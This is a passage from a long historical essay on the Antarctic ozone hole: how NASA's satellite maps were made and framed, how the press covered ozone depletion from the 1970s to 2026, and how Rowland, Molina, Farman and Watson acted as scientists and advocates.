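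The British scientists Farman and Shanklin have both said that NASA had not looked at the rejected data. Farman told an oral historian that the software had been flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and "no-one was looking at it", according to an excerpt that a reader posted below Schmidt's article. They were wrong about this, but they had a better complaint about how NASA handled a letter. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia to report values of around 200 DU and ask whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops replied that it had passed the letter to one of its ozone scientists, but there is no record that he contacted the satellite team at Goddard.

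Bhartia and McPeters point out that Goddard could not have confirmed the values in 1983 because it had not yet processed the data. But the letter would have been very useful the following summer, when it would have given the team ground measurements that agreed with the satellite's and a reason to doubt those from the South Pole.

Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls an earlier hint. As a junior programmer in 1978, he mapped where an older satellite's readings for 1970 and 1971 had failed the software's checks. Readings that failed because the ozone seemed impossibly low were mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed his map for most of an hour without settling what it meant. He says he likes to claim that he discovered the ozone hole, though he saw only an early indication of it.

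### Contours, colours and the view from the pole

A satellite records ozone as a long list of numbers, each with a place and a time, rather than as a photograph. The NASA scientists had to decide how to turn those numbers into an image.

They used contour lines, which join points of equal value, like the lines of equal height on a hiking map. In *The Creation of Global Imaginaries*, Grevsmühl places this choice in a long tradition of weather and atmospheric maps. Contours helped viewers see a continuous field of numbers as an object with a shape. Someone used to hiking maps will readily see closed rings as a hill or a pit.

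The scientists also showed the Earth from above the South Pole. In this view, the low ozone values formed a rough circle in the middle of the picture, which was easy to see as a hole. On an ordinary rectangular world map, they would have formed a ragged band across Antarctica, which appears as a strip along the bottom edge. The polar view also drew attention to a continent that most people rarely thought about.

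Then the scientists added false colour, assigning colours to measured values so that a map could show something the eye cannot see. The earliest NASA maps ran from light blue for high ozone to yellow and red for the lowest values. The most common modern version reverses this, with red and pink for high ozone and blue and purple for the hole. But NASA's annual *World of Change* series, which runs to 2026, still shows the hole in red and yellow.

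Red and yellow are warning colours and probably make the hole look inflamed, though some viewers may take them for heat. Blue and purple probably make it look deep, as on a sea chart. Someone used to one colour scheme can misread a map in the other, because red marks the thinnest ozone in one and the thickest in the other. A colour key prevents this, but editors may leave it out.

A single map also lacks the British graph's main strength, which is showing change over time. The NASA team therefore put two maps side by side, one for 3 October 1979 and one for the same date in 1983. Ozone over Antarctica had fallen greatly between them, while ozone at lower latitudes looked much the same. The area of low ozone could also change shape quickly, and between 1 and 3 October 1983 it turned and spread as far as the tip of South America.

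| | British graph | NASA map |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | A ground station at Halley Bay | TOMS, on the Nimbus 7 satellite |
| Area covered | One place | The Southern Hemisphere |
| Period covered | Every October from 1957 to 1984 | One day |
| How the loss appears | Points falling steeply to the right | A closed patch over Antarctica |
| CFCs | On the same graph, with the scale inverted | Not included |

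### From Prague to the New York Times

Pawan Bhartia of the NASA team showed the map for 1 October 1983 at the Prague conference in August 1985. It confirmed the British result and showed that the ozone loss covered an area the size of a continent. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, an interview for NASA (Hansen, 2012), he said, "All hell broke loose, particularly in the media".

The press took more than two months to react. Later in August, the map attracted a lot of attention at a meeting of ozone scientists in Salzburg, organised by Donald Heath, the lead scientist for the satellite's other ozone instrument. Sherwood Rowland attended and, according to Bhartia and McPeters, borrowed a copy of the image from Heath and gave it to the *New York Times*. The newspaper printed a simplified version on 7 November, with a black area over Antarctica. The report ran on page B21 under the headline "Low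 Ozone Level Found Above Antarctica" and made clear that scientists did not yet agree on the cause.

The map that made the ozone hole famous first reached the public on an inside page, after Rowland, a chemist from outside the NASA team, released it. The NASA scientists did not publish their analysis in a journal until August 1986. By then magazines and newspapers in many countries had printed similar maps, although the scientific case against CFCs was still incomplete. Rowland took a risk by releasing the map so early, because if the rival explanations had proved right, the public would have associated CFCs with a false alarm.

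Farman, who had received little response to his own paper, heard about the maps from the American embassy in London. A caller told him that the NASA scientist Robert Watson was bringing some over, and invited him to see them.

### Where the word came from

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin did not call the thinning a hole. Schmidt identifies a *New York Times* article of November 1985 as the first public use of the word, and says Rowland had coined it some months earlier. A 2010 blog post, *ozone hole 25 years*, whose writer had interviewed many of the scientists for a book, also credits Rowland. Farman thought the name came from a NASA press release and a *Washington Post* article. He said someone had probably just remarked that the map looked like a hole, and that nobody quite owned up to it. The case for Rowland is stronger, but Farman's guess about how the idea arose is plausible, because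 a hole is much easier to see on the map than on the graph.

Some scientists disliked the word "hole". The NASA authors wanted to use it in their 1986 paper, but the journal's referees objected, and the published title refers to a "springtime Antarctic ozone decrease". The referees had a point, since some ozone remained everywhere, but "decrease" would not have conveyed how sudden the loss was, or that it had a place and a size. Shanklin thinks that "ozone hole" helped because people feel that holes need filling in. Surveys later found that the word had also misled some people.

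Scientists now define the edge of the hole as 220 DU. NASA justifies this threshold by saying that nobody had observed lower values before 1979, but a satellite it launched in 1970 had occasionally recorded about 200 DU over Antarctica, though scientists could not tell whether those readings were real. By this definition, there was already a small hole in 1979, when the lowest reading was 194 DU. The minimum fell to 154 DU in 1983 and 124 DU in 1985.

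### What the map left out

The edge of the ozone hole is set at 220 DU, though nothing special happens to the atmosphere at that value. NASA's *Antarctic Ozone Hole Maximum Area, 1979-2025* (2026) marks the threshold with a yellow line, and the colours continue on both sides of it. If ozone at some place falls from 222 to 218 DU, a change of less than 2 per cent, that place now counts as part of the hole. The area of the hole stays the same when ozone already below the threshold falls from 180 to 120 DU. Ozone also thinned outside the hole. Between 1979 and 1985, the October minimum over Antarctica fell by 40 per cent, and the ring of high ozone around it fell by 20 per cent.

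The maps did not show CFCs. Someone who saw only the picture would have learned that something was wrong over Antarctica, but not what had caused it or what to do about it. The British graph was obscure, but it included the suspected chemicals. The maps also did not show who had released the CFCs. Most emissions came from the industrial countries of the Northern Hemisphere, thousands of kilometres from the area in the picture, so viewers needed the accompanying words to make the connection.

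They also had to explain the danger to people. Bhartia told Hansen that the picture scared people who thought the hole might give them cancer, although the heavy loss was mostly over Antarctica, where few people live, and lasted about two months a year. The much smaller loss over the middle latitudes would hardly have shown on a map coloured to highlight the severe loss over Antarctica.

Grevsmühl asks more generally whose view such an image represents, and borrows the geographer Mike Hulme's distinction between a "view from everywhere" and a "view from everyone". Particular people make an image of the whole planet with particular equipment, even though it looks neutral. The ozone maps came from a wealthy American agency, and Grevsmühl notes that the systems for watching the planet grew mostly out of Cold War programmes. He argues that pictures of the whole Earth promote Western ideas of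 science and nature, and that by leaving out the emitters they hide the differences in power between those who caused the problem and everyone else. He thinks this matters more once governments use the images to make decisions.

Grevsmühl's point about the emitters is convincing. A map without them can suggest that humanity as a whole damaged the ozone layer, when a minority of countries had used most of the CFCs. A second map, of CFC use by country, would easily have corrected this and shown viewers which governments to press. His claim about Western values is harder to assess, because he raises it mainly as a question and does not report how people in Africa or Asia understood the images. Anyone could reprint NASA's maps for free, but very few countries could have produced or checked them. The problem with the South Pole station also suggests that a global view depends on local measurements,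 since the NASA team did not trust its satellite data until readings from a ground station matched them.

NASA concluded that such pictures worked. In 1988 it set up a Scientific Visualization Studio at Goddard, and it also released a video atlas of ozone maps from 1978 to 1988. The atlas played the daily maps in sequence to show the hole opening and closing with the seasons, which a single map cannot show.

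### The 2026 hole

The annual map is harder to use now that the ozone layer is recovering. In November 2026 American scientists, who had been saying for years that the problem was getting better, had to explain why the hole was the largest in a decade. NOAA (2026) reported that it covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States, making it the seventh largest in 48 years. It peaked on 18 September at 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90 per cent of the single-day record.

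The cause was the weather. Large-scale waves normally travel up from the lower atmosphere and disturb the polar vortex, but in August and September they were unusually weak. The vortex stayed strong, and its fastest winds blew several degrees of latitude further from the pole than usual, so it enclosed a larger area of the very cold air in which chlorine destroys ozone.

The 2026 hole was wide but not exceptionally deep. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) notes that other large holes were deeper, but the outline on a map doesn't show depth. Which hole was "largest" also depends on the measure. The hole had its greatest single-day area in 2000 and its greatest average area in 2006, while the lowest ozone value, 73 DU, dates from 1994. With several measures available, a reporter can find a record more often than the state of the ozone layer warrants. In 2006 The New York Sun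 ran the headline "Scientists: Ozone Hole Bigger Than Ever". That was accurate for the average area, but the chemicals responsible had peaked around 2000 and were already declining.

Comparing two recent years can mislead even more. In 2019 unusual weather produced the smallest hole since 1982. Someone who saw only the maps for 2019 and 2026 would conclude that the ozone layer was collapsing and the Montreal Protocol had failed, though the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen slightly over those seven years. The yearly maps also show extremes, because NASA picks the day when the hole was deepest or largest.

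The trend takes many years of data to establish, and its future course is still uncertain. In 2018 scientists reported that ozone depletion during the Antarctic winter had decreased by 20 per cent between 2005 and 2016, the first direct satellite evidence of recovery. The British Antarctic Survey has extrapolated the yearly minimum values at Halley in two ways. A straight line puts the last year with an ozone hole at 2070, while a curve puts it at 2035, though with a very large margin of error. Scientists could see the collapse in 27 years of graph points, but twice as many are not enough to date the recovery to within a few decades, so one more map will not settle the date.

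NOAA handled this well. In one line under a plain headline about the measurements, it attributed the greater loss to the weather and described the long-term recovery as "still on track". It named the weather as the cause again in the article's first sentence, before giving the ranking. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, said in the article that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak. He said another sign of recovery is that the hole has been forming later in the season in recent years.

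NASA also attributes the small hole of 2019 to the weather, when it could easily have presented it as proof that the treaty was working. That makes its explanation for 2026 more credible, since a sceptic might otherwise object that scientists can always blame the weather for a bad year and credit the treaty for a good one.

The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, was less careful. In an article of 9 November, it described the hole as one of the ten largest on record and sensibly explained that it was less severe than some earlier ones. But it also said that the hole would probably have been larger if ozone-depleting substances had "remained at ore-industrial levels". This was presumably a misprint for "pre-industrial", which would still be wrong, because there were no CFCs in pre-industrial times and there would have been no hole.

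## Getting ozone into the news and keeping it there

Ozone depletion stayed in the news, on and off, for more than twenty years, whereas a striking picture can keep a subject there for a week or two. American coverage began with a burst of stories about spray cans between 1974 and 1978, then almost stopped in the early 1980s. It grew after the discovery of the Antarctic hole in 1985, was heaviest from 1987 to 1990, and then declined. The hazard kept growing after coverage declined, with chlorine and bromine levels over the middle latitudes rising until 1998.

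### From spray cans to the treaty

Newspapers paid little attention to Molina and Rowland's paper when it appeared in June 1974. Wide coverage began on 26 September, when Walter Sullivan reported on the front page of the *New York Times* that aerosol gases might threaten the ozone layer. Most American bathrooms had a spray can, so readers could see at once how the story affected them. That autumn a character in the television comedy *All in the Family* warned his wife about the gas in her hairspray.

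The focus on spray cans also meant that the story had an end point, which came when the US government banned CFC propellants in 1978. After that, reporters had little to write about except revised estimates of ozone loss far in the future. For *Good press, bad press*, David Howland (2006) worked with Mimi Becker and Lawrence Prelli to collect ozone stories by the *New York Times* and two wire services, the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI), which supply other news outlets. They found 90 stories from 1980 to 1987, two-thirds of them from 1987. In the previous seven years, the three organisations together had produced about 30, or one every three months.

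Some early stories were reassuring. In 1982 a scientist at DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, told a reporter that new calculations combining the effects of several chemicals suggested the ozone layer would not change over the next century.

The discovery of the hole did not change this at once. The *New York Times* printed the first satellite image on an inside page, and most of the increase in coverage came more than a year later. Howland and his colleagues found that coverage peaked in March 1987, when American scientists reported results from Antarctica, and again in May, when treaty talks in Geneva coincided with a Senate hearing and the Hodel affair. There were further peaks in September, when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and in December, when attention turned to how the United States would comply.

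Ozone last dominated the American news in February 1992, after NASA warned that a hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. From then on, reporters had little to cover besides the annual measurements, the treaty meetings and a dispute over whether scientists had exaggerated the danger.

### What a story count measures

Story counts depend heavily on where and how researchers search. The table compares four searches, two of them for climate change.

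| Search | Outlets and years | Search terms | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howland, Becker and Prelli: ozone | AP, UPI, *New York Times*, 1980–87 | "stratospheric ozone", "ozone hole" or "Montreal Protocol", anywhere in the text | 90 |
| Howland: ozone | The same, 1980–2004 | The same terms, in headlines, opening lines or index terms | 343 |
| Howland: climate | The same, 1980–2004 | "climate change", "global warming" or "Kyoto Protocol", in the same places | 21,637, or about 14,800 without duplicates |
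| Carvalho: climate | *Guardian*, *Times*, *Independent*, 1985–97 | Articles about climate change | Over 2,000 |

Howland's search terms probably exaggerate the rise in ozone coverage. Hardly any story would have mentioned an "ozone hole" before 1985, and none could have mentioned the "Montreal Protocol" before the treaty existed. A 1981 story that referred only to "the ozone layer" would not have matched any of his terms. His search also starts in 1980, the first year all three sources were available online, so it leaves out coverage of the earlier debate over spray cans.

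Duplicates can distort a trend as well. Wire services often send out nearly the same story for morning and evening papers, and AP added an online service in 1997. Howland checked a batch of 50 AP climate stories from after that change and found that half were duplicates. A researcher who plotted the raw numbers would have seen an apparent surge of interest in climate change, due partly to the new way AP distributed its stories.

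Even a clean count measures only how much attention news organisations gave a subject. It gives a front-page report the same weight as a paragraph on page 21, and it cannot show whether anyone read or believed either. By 1993 far more Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect than in 1987, but they were less worried about global warming than in 1989, according to figures in the National Association of Science Writers' *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*.

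A count of news stories is also weak evidence that coverage influenced governments. Many of the 1987 stories were about the treaty negotiations, so coverage rose partly because governments were already acting. DuPont had endorsed international controls in October 1986, before most of the stories in Howland's sample appeared. Howland concludes that the timing of the arguments in the news "paralleled" the treaty's success, and his data can't support a stronger claim.

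### Why several hazards became news together

Ozone depletion, global warming and the clearing of rainforests were among the global hazards that became major American news in the late 1980s, after experts had discussed them for years. The sociologist Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee argued in 1993 that nobody had planned this. Each problem had its own scientists and campaigners, and several happened to become important stories at about the same time. Each story then drew attention to the others, and reporters began to emphasise what they had in common. Mazur and Lee credit the coverage mainly to the *New York Times*, a few other national news organisations and their sources.

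Ozone depletion and global warming really were linked, since CFCs both destroy ozone and act as greenhouse gases. A month after the Montreal Protocol, *Time* ran a cover story on both problems, *The Heat Is On* (Lemonick, 1987), but its summary mentioned only the threat to the climate.

In a later article (1998), Mazur listed ozone among the reasons global warming gained coverage in the American press. *Climate change in the news* (Carvalho, 2000) summarises the point as ozone carrying along "its sister issue". Other reasons were the hot, dry American summer of 1988 and NASA scientist James Hansen's testimony about warming that year. Mazur thought coverage of the global environment fell in the early 1990s because the subject was no longer new and there was no major story after 1992.

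If more coverage of one environmental issue led to more coverage of the others, then less coverage of one should also have led to less of the others, and the decline fits that. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that editors turned to the Gulf War and the recession and dropped the environment as a whole. Either way, campaigners on a single issue had limited control over how much coverage it received.

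### What made ozone easy to report

A slow loss of ozone gives a daily newspaper no obvious day to report it. After 1985, however, reporters had a yearly event to cover. The hole opens around August or September and closes by about December, so every southern spring they could ask whether it was larger than the year before, and scientists could answer with a number and a new map.

Expeditions gave reporters people and places to write about. In August and September 1987 NASA flew research aircraft into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol while the flights were still under way, so one report could cover both. On 2 October The Press (1987), a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, described the expedition's early findings and then the treaty, which New Zealand and other countries had signed two weeks earlier. It explained that a review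 of the treaty planned for 1990 would use the results, which gave readers a reason to expect more news. Later treaty meetings, such as those in London and Copenhagen, gave reporters further occasions to cover ozone.

Reporters also had a familiar product to blame, the spray can, which was still the usual symbol of ozone depletion in 1987. That was misleading for American readers, since nearly all their aerosols had been free of CFCs for years, but it was fair in countries that still allowed CFCs in spray cans.

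### The arguments in the stories

Howland and his colleagues also counted the arguments in the stories, defining an argument as a claim with a reason for it. They classified each one by subject and by whether it supported the goals and principles of the Montreal Protocol. The "for" category was broad enough to include a plain statement that CFCs destroy ozone, so a high score does not mean that reporters were campaigning for the treaty.

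In the 90 early stories, 79 per cent of the 294 arguments were "for". Howland then coded a larger set of stories from 1980 to 2004. He also coded a sample of climate stories, comparing them in the same way with the goals of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

| Subject of the argument | Ozone: for | Ozone: against | Climate: for | Climate: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and environment | 239 | 47 | 460 | 157 |
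| Politics | 152 | 61 | 322 | 288 |
| Health and society | 135 | 24 | 240 | 86 |
| Economics | 55 | 61 | 203 | 204 |
| All | 581 | 193 | 1,225 | 735 |

Arguments about ozone ran three to one in favour overall, but the ratio varied widely by subject. Scientific arguments ran five to one in favour, while economic arguments were almost evenly split, as they were for climate. But economics made up only 15 per cent of the ozone arguments, against 21 per cent for climate, so the Montreal Protocol did well in the news partly because the stories were mostly about other subjects. These figures are approximate. In a test on 49 of the early stories, different coders agreed on about 89 per cent of decisions about direction and subject, but much less reliably on which arguments were economic.

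Most of the arguments in the early sample came from officials and experts, or were about them. Howland and his colleagues linked 113 arguments to scientists, 92 to the US government and 32 to industry, but only 10 to environmental groups. They found no ordinary citizens speaking for themselves, and the public appeared only as potential victims of skin cancer. Just five arguments dealt with who would make sure that countries kept their promises under the treaty.

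American magazines presented CFCs as a health problem more often than they did acid rain, a rival environmental story of the period. Of 38 articles on CFCs, 79 per cent mentioned harm to health and 5 per cent mentioned economic consequences. Of 76 articles on acid rain, 25 per cent mentioned health and 33 per cent mentioned economic consequences. Sports and outdoor magazines carried 20 of the acid-rain articles, because acid lakes kill fish, but only one of those on CFCs. Business magazines tended to take industry's side on acid rain but not on CFCs, though they ran only four articles on CFCs, so this difference could easily be chance.

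### Britain, Germany and Chile

British scientists discovered the ozone hole, but the British press was slower than the American press to cover the global atmosphere as a political issue. Carvalho found almost nothing on climate change in the *Guardian*, the *Times* and the *Independent* before 1988, and an average of only ten articles per paper in 1988. In September of that year the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the Royal Society that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of the planet itself". Coverage in 1989 was five to ten times that of 1988. Carvalho concludes that British newspapers waited for the government to show interest. Her figures are only indirect evidence for ozone because she counted articles about climate, but Thatcher made ozone part of the same cause.

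Some British coverage of ozone came earlier. Three days after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, The Spectator (1987), a political weekly, described the hole on the satellite map as "a bruise on the earth's surface". The phrase describes the colours well, but the article said the hole was largest in mid-November, about two months after its actual peak.

The most famous coverage in West Germany was a cover of the news magazine *Der Spiegel* showing a black hole in a blue sky, a giant spray can and the words "The Ozone Hole". Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, an article for the Max Planck Society, dates the cover to late November 1987. Other accounts say August, but November is much more likely because the story reported results from the NASA flights, which had barely begun in August. The mistake may come from another well-known *Spiegel* cover, from August 1986, which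 illustrated climate change by showing Cologne Cathedral half under water. Schröder says the ozone cover made the German public grasp for the first time how serious the problem was, but he cites no survey to support this.

The hole was local news for newspapers in southern Chile because its edge sometimes passed over Punta Arenas, while American and German readers were learning about a distant place. On 28 August 1987, the Punta Arenas daily La Prensa Austral reported that Robert Watson, the head of the NASA project, had visited the regional governor the day before. Its headline, *Si el hoyo de ozono crece en su tamaño estarían afectados* (1987), was Watson's warning that people and nature would suffer if the hole grew.

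### The blinded sheep of Patagonia

Reports spread around the world that the ozone hole was blinding sheep in Patagonia, the southern end of South America. Howland includes "tales of blinded livestock" in his summary of American coverage, and Schröder still repeats farmers' reports without saying whether they were true.

They were almost certainly wrong about the cause. The hole reached southern Chile for only a few days at a time, in spring, when the sun is still fairly low. In 1995, Oliver Schein, an eye specialist at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues published an investigation of the area around Punta Arenas. They calculated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, the hole had added only about 1 per cent to a year's exposure to UV-B. They found no eye or skin disease in people or animals that they could attribute to it. Infectious pinkeye, which is common in sheep and can blind them,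 is a much more likely explanation.

The farmers may well have had blind sheep, and a reporter who visited could have seen the animals and quoted their owners accurately. But to judge whether ozone depletion was to blame, reporters also needed to ask a vet whether the disease was new and a physicist how much stronger the sunlight had become. They had a strong incentive not to ask, because the sheep gave them visible victims of ozone depletion, which they had otherwise lacked. The error later helped people who wanted to argue that the whole problem was a scare.

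### Equal treatment of unequal evidence

Reporters could also mislead by giving a weak theory the same prominence as a strong one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) argued that leading American newspapers had skewed public understanding of global warming by habitually balancing each view with its opposite. Watson told Howland he thought American climate coverage gave sceptics almost as much space as the scientific mainstream.

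Coverage of ozone suffered less from this, judging by the five-to-one ratio of scientific arguments. Reporting rival theories was also reasonable until late 1987. A professor at Clarkson University argued that the Antarctic stratosphere had cooled by 16°C and that this alone could explain the loss of ozone. Researchers tested that idea. But AP also ran a story in 1987 under the headline "Theory Blames Ozone Loss on Snowballs from Space". One of the two people who proposed the theory told the agency that new theories always met hostility from people with established views, though this applies to bad theories as well as good ones.

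The evidence much more strongly favored chlorine as the cause after NASA flew aircraft into the ozone hole. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, and the aircraft measured about 15 times as much of it inside the hole as outside, along with less than half as much ozone. A reporter who still presented the cause as an open question after that gave readers a false idea of the evidence, even if every quotation was accurate.

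### The sceptical backlash

From about 1991 to 1995, several American writers and broadcasters argued that the ozone threat was exaggerated or invented. The best-known was Rush Limbaugh, a radio host who attacked "environmentalist wackos" in a best-selling book. Sports Illustrated's *Garbage Time* (1993) traced much of what he said about ozone to *Trashing the Planet* (1990), by Dixy Lee Ray, a former governor of Washington state and head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Ray relied heavily on articles by Rogelio Maduro.

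Their main argument was that nature releases far more chlorine than industry does. Ray wrote that the 1976 eruption of Mount Augustine in Alaska had put hundreds of times as much chlorine into the stratosphere as industry produces in a year, but the figure came from a scientist's estimate for an enormous prehistoric eruption in California. More generally, volcanoes and sea spray release chlorine in forms that dissolve in water, so rain removes most of it before it can reach the stratosphere, but rain does not wash out CFCs.

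The science writer Ronald Bailey made a more careful version of the sceptics' case in *The Hole Story*, published in Reason in June 1992. He accepted that most scientists blamed CFCs for the Antarctic hole, though he included the views of a few who did not. He argued that ozone depletion was "less a crisis than a nuisance" and that governments should deal with it calmly. He thought NASA had publicised the danger of a northern hole to protect its budget, and quoted a government meteorologist who said, "This is about money". He also complained that reporters left out comparisons that put the risk in proportion. He wrote that a 5 per cent loss of ozone would increase a person's exposure to ultraviolet light about as much as moving 60 miles south, from Palm Beach to Miami.

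That comparison is roughly right. Bailey says that Minnesota gets half as much ultraviolet light as Georgia and Florida, about 1,000 miles further south. If the light increases by the same percentage with each mile, the 6.3 per cent rise caused by a 5 per cent ozone loss is equivalent to moving about 90 miles south. But on the middle estimate worked out earlier, the same loss would also cause about 45,000 extra skin cancers a year among the roughly 240 million people in the United States. The number of cancers is more useful than Bailey's comparison to a government deciding whether to ban a chemical, though the comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to worry about their own exposure.

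Bailey also pointed out that ozone over the United States naturally varies by as much as 50 per cent, with no apparent harm. But these swings go in both directions and largely cancel out over a lifetime, whereas a lasting loss lowers the average. The average matters because skin cancer depends largely on exposure over many years.

His weakest evidence was a claim he cited from the atmospheric physicist Fred Singer, that instruments at Halley Bay had recorded only 150 DU in 1956 and 1957, long before CFCs could have had any effect. But Gordon Dobson, who invented the instrument, had written that the spring values were about 150 DU lower than he expected from measurements in the Arctic. That put them at around 300 DU, where the British graph begins.

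The sceptics had a stronger case against the alarm of February 1992. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes* said that if a huge northern hole did not open that year, "it could easily do so a year or two later". None did, and Schröder dates the first comparable hole over the Arctic to 2020. There has never been one over the United States. A NASA scientist admitted to Bailey that the agency had "really jumped the gun". The desire for funding may have influenced how NASA presented its findings, but it cannot explain the ozone loss itself, which British scientists had reported first.

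Scientists struggled to reach the people who had heard the false claims. Rowland's 1993 presidential address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science was about the spread of misinformation, and *Science* and *Chemical & Engineering News* published rebuttals. But as *Sports Illustrated* noted, these publications reached only specialised readers, while Limbaugh's book was a best-seller. The magazine's own correction probably reached more of Limbaugh's audience.

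In September 1995 two Republican congressmen, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, asked a House subcommittee to support repealing or delaying the American ban on CFCs, and Singer testified that the science was still unsettled. Three weeks later the Nobel committee announced the chemistry prize for Crutzen, Molina and Rowland. Congress left the ban in place, and American companies stopped making CFCs for nearly all domestic uses at the end of the year.

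## Atmospheric chemists as public advocates

When Rowland and Molina won the Nobel Prize in 1995, they had been arguing publicly against CFCs for 21 years. Few of their colleagues had done the same. A scientist who discovers a hazard can publish the finding and leave the response to others, explain it when officials ask, or call for a ban. An early call for a ban can bring one about years sooner, but the scientist may turn out to be wrong, and may lose the reputation for neutrality that makes people listen.

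### Rowland and Molina's campaign

In 1972 Rowland learned at a meeting that the British scientist James Lovelock had found a CFC in the air of both hemispheres. The following year he and Molina began investigating what happened to it. Rowland and Molina (2001) recall in *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* that once they realised the gas threatened the ozone layer, they decided to publish in a journal before talking to newspapers, because they thought nobody would believe the story otherwise. Their *Nature* paper attracted little notice at first, which Molina later found unsurprising because the paper described an invisible gas damaging an invisible layer that blocked invisible rays.

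In September Rowland and Molina told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that CFCs should not be released into the atmosphere at all. They brought five copies of a 150-page technical report. The society organised a press conference, which brought national coverage, and about 250 more copies of the report went out over the next few weeks, according to Rowland (1987). In late October the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel of five scientists, including Rowland, to estimate how urgent the problem was. A House subcommittee held hearings in December. For the next two years Rowland, Molina and the atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone were the ones who testified about the danger to Congress and state legislatures.

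Molina said he and Rowland wanted press coverage because it was the way to get regulators' attention. He thought scientists who believed they had found an environmental threat had a responsibility to do more than publish, and he saw nobody else who would take that on. When a congressional aide asked the two men in 2000 how they had decided to become advocates, Rowland answered, "If not us, who? If not now, when?"

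CFC production was worth about $2 billion in 1974, and the industry estimated that another $200 billion of business depended on it. The chair of DuPont called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to History of Information's *Rowland & Molina Suggest that CFCs Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* accused the two chemists of being KGB agents who wanted to destroy capitalism, according to Rowland's obituary in the *New York Times*, as quoted by the American environmental group EDF.

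Rowland's advocacy also hurt his standing among academics. For years he received few invitations to speak, according to New Statesman (2012). The sociologist Reiner Grundmann notes in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002) that many colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. Some of these accounts come from admirers writing after his death, and he was never a complete outcast. In 1983 he, Molina and the chemist Harold Johnston shared the Tyler Prize, an award for environmental achievement.

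Rowland also had little to show for his efforts at first. A few years after the American ban on CFC spray cans, he showed Paul Brodeur of the *New Yorker* a cutting about a company that had invested $10 million in a new CFC plant. Rowland said he felt as if he had "circled the board and returned to Square One", according to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a set of notes to a book on climate politics.

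### The danger of being wrong

In 1976 Rowland and Molina found a mistake in their own work. They had assumed that the stratosphere contained very little chlorine nitrate, a compound that holds chlorine in a form harmless to ozone. When they made some in the laboratory, they found it could last long enough to matter. If it locked up a lot of chlorine, CFCs would destroy less ozone than they had predicted. The National Academy of Sciences was about to publish its first full report on the problem in April, but had to delay it for about six months while scientists redid the calculations.

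The episode supports both sides of the argument about advocacy. Two people who had spent 18 months calling for controls on CFCs had a key part of the chemistry wrong. But they announced the problem themselves, even though it weakened their case, and an advocate who does this gives people a reason to trust the next warning.

The Academy's report came out in two volumes that September. Rowland summed up the first as "yes" and the second as "but", and joked that the Academy had in effect said of him and Molina that "if they are kooks they're hiding it well". One newspaper headline read "Aerosol Ban Opposed by Science Unit", but Rowland was relieved that a respected institution had confirmed that the theory was sound.

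Lovelock, whose measurements had prompted Rowland's question, thought the Americans were moving too fast and called for "British caution". When he reported those measurements in 1973, he wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". He later said he had meant that they were not poisonous at such low levels. His caution was reasonable in 1974, when nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and official forecasts swung widely over the next ten years.

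Rowland answered that waiting for proof was also a risky decision, because CFCs last so long that by the time anyone could measure the damage, it would be too late to prevent several more decades of it. In 1986, when the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute, he asked what use it was to develop a science that could make predictions if people would only "stand around and wait for them to come true". The line is now well known, and RealClimate's *Sherwood Rowland, CFCs, ozone depletion and the public role of scientists* (2012) quotes it as an inspiration to younger scientists.

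Most of the industry's scientists changed their minds only after the Antarctic discovery, and they did not all do so at once. In June 1986 Robert Orfeo, representing the CFC manufacturers, told a Senate hearing that further regulation was not justified. The industry stressed that the hole might be natural. DuPont endorsed international controls four months after the hearing.

### Joseph Farman

Farman hesitated to publish the British measurements until he was sure of them. ICI, a British company that made CFCs, obtained a copy of the paper before it appeared and telephoned to tell him not to publish it, saying it was not science. Farman agreed that it proved nothing, but said he would publish it anyway. The head of his division at the British Antarctic Survey also tried to stop the paper, writing to the Met Office, the national weather service, that it would be very embarrassing if Farman's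 inferences were wrong. Both stories come from Klimazwiebel's *Joseph Farman, 1930-2013* (2013), an obituary by Grundmann, who had interviewed Farman.

Farman was not campaigning for anything, but his employers worried about the Survey's reputation because he had suggested a cause in a scientific journal. Publishing quietly is safer than holding a press conference, but it doesn't prevent controversy if the finding threatens an industry.

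Farman gave few interviews afterwards and did not seek publicity, but he tried to influence policy. At his retirement party in 1990, a colleague praised him for persuading governments "to take, first of all, him, and then the situation, seriously", according to a transcript published by the BAS Club (2023), whose members have worked for the British Antarctic Survey. The speaker called this work a "crusade" and said Farman would continue it through the Ozone Secretariat. Colleagues at Cambridge University's Yusuf Hamied Department of Chemistry described it as brave and very influential.

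### Robert Watson

Watson, who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, took care not to say in public whether governments should regulate CFCs. He chaired the international scientific assessments and believed that if the chair took sides, "no one is going to trust the answers". He told Grundmann this in a mid-1990s interview, which Klimazwiebel (2015) published in full. Watson did not object to Rowland's campaign, because Rowland spoke only for himself.

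By 1980 Watson had counted at least six assessments of the ozone problem, by bodies including NASA, the European Community and the British government. They agreed on the main points, but industry and others focused on the differences. Watson set out to replace them with a single report, written by one or two hundred scientists and reviewed by another hundred or so.

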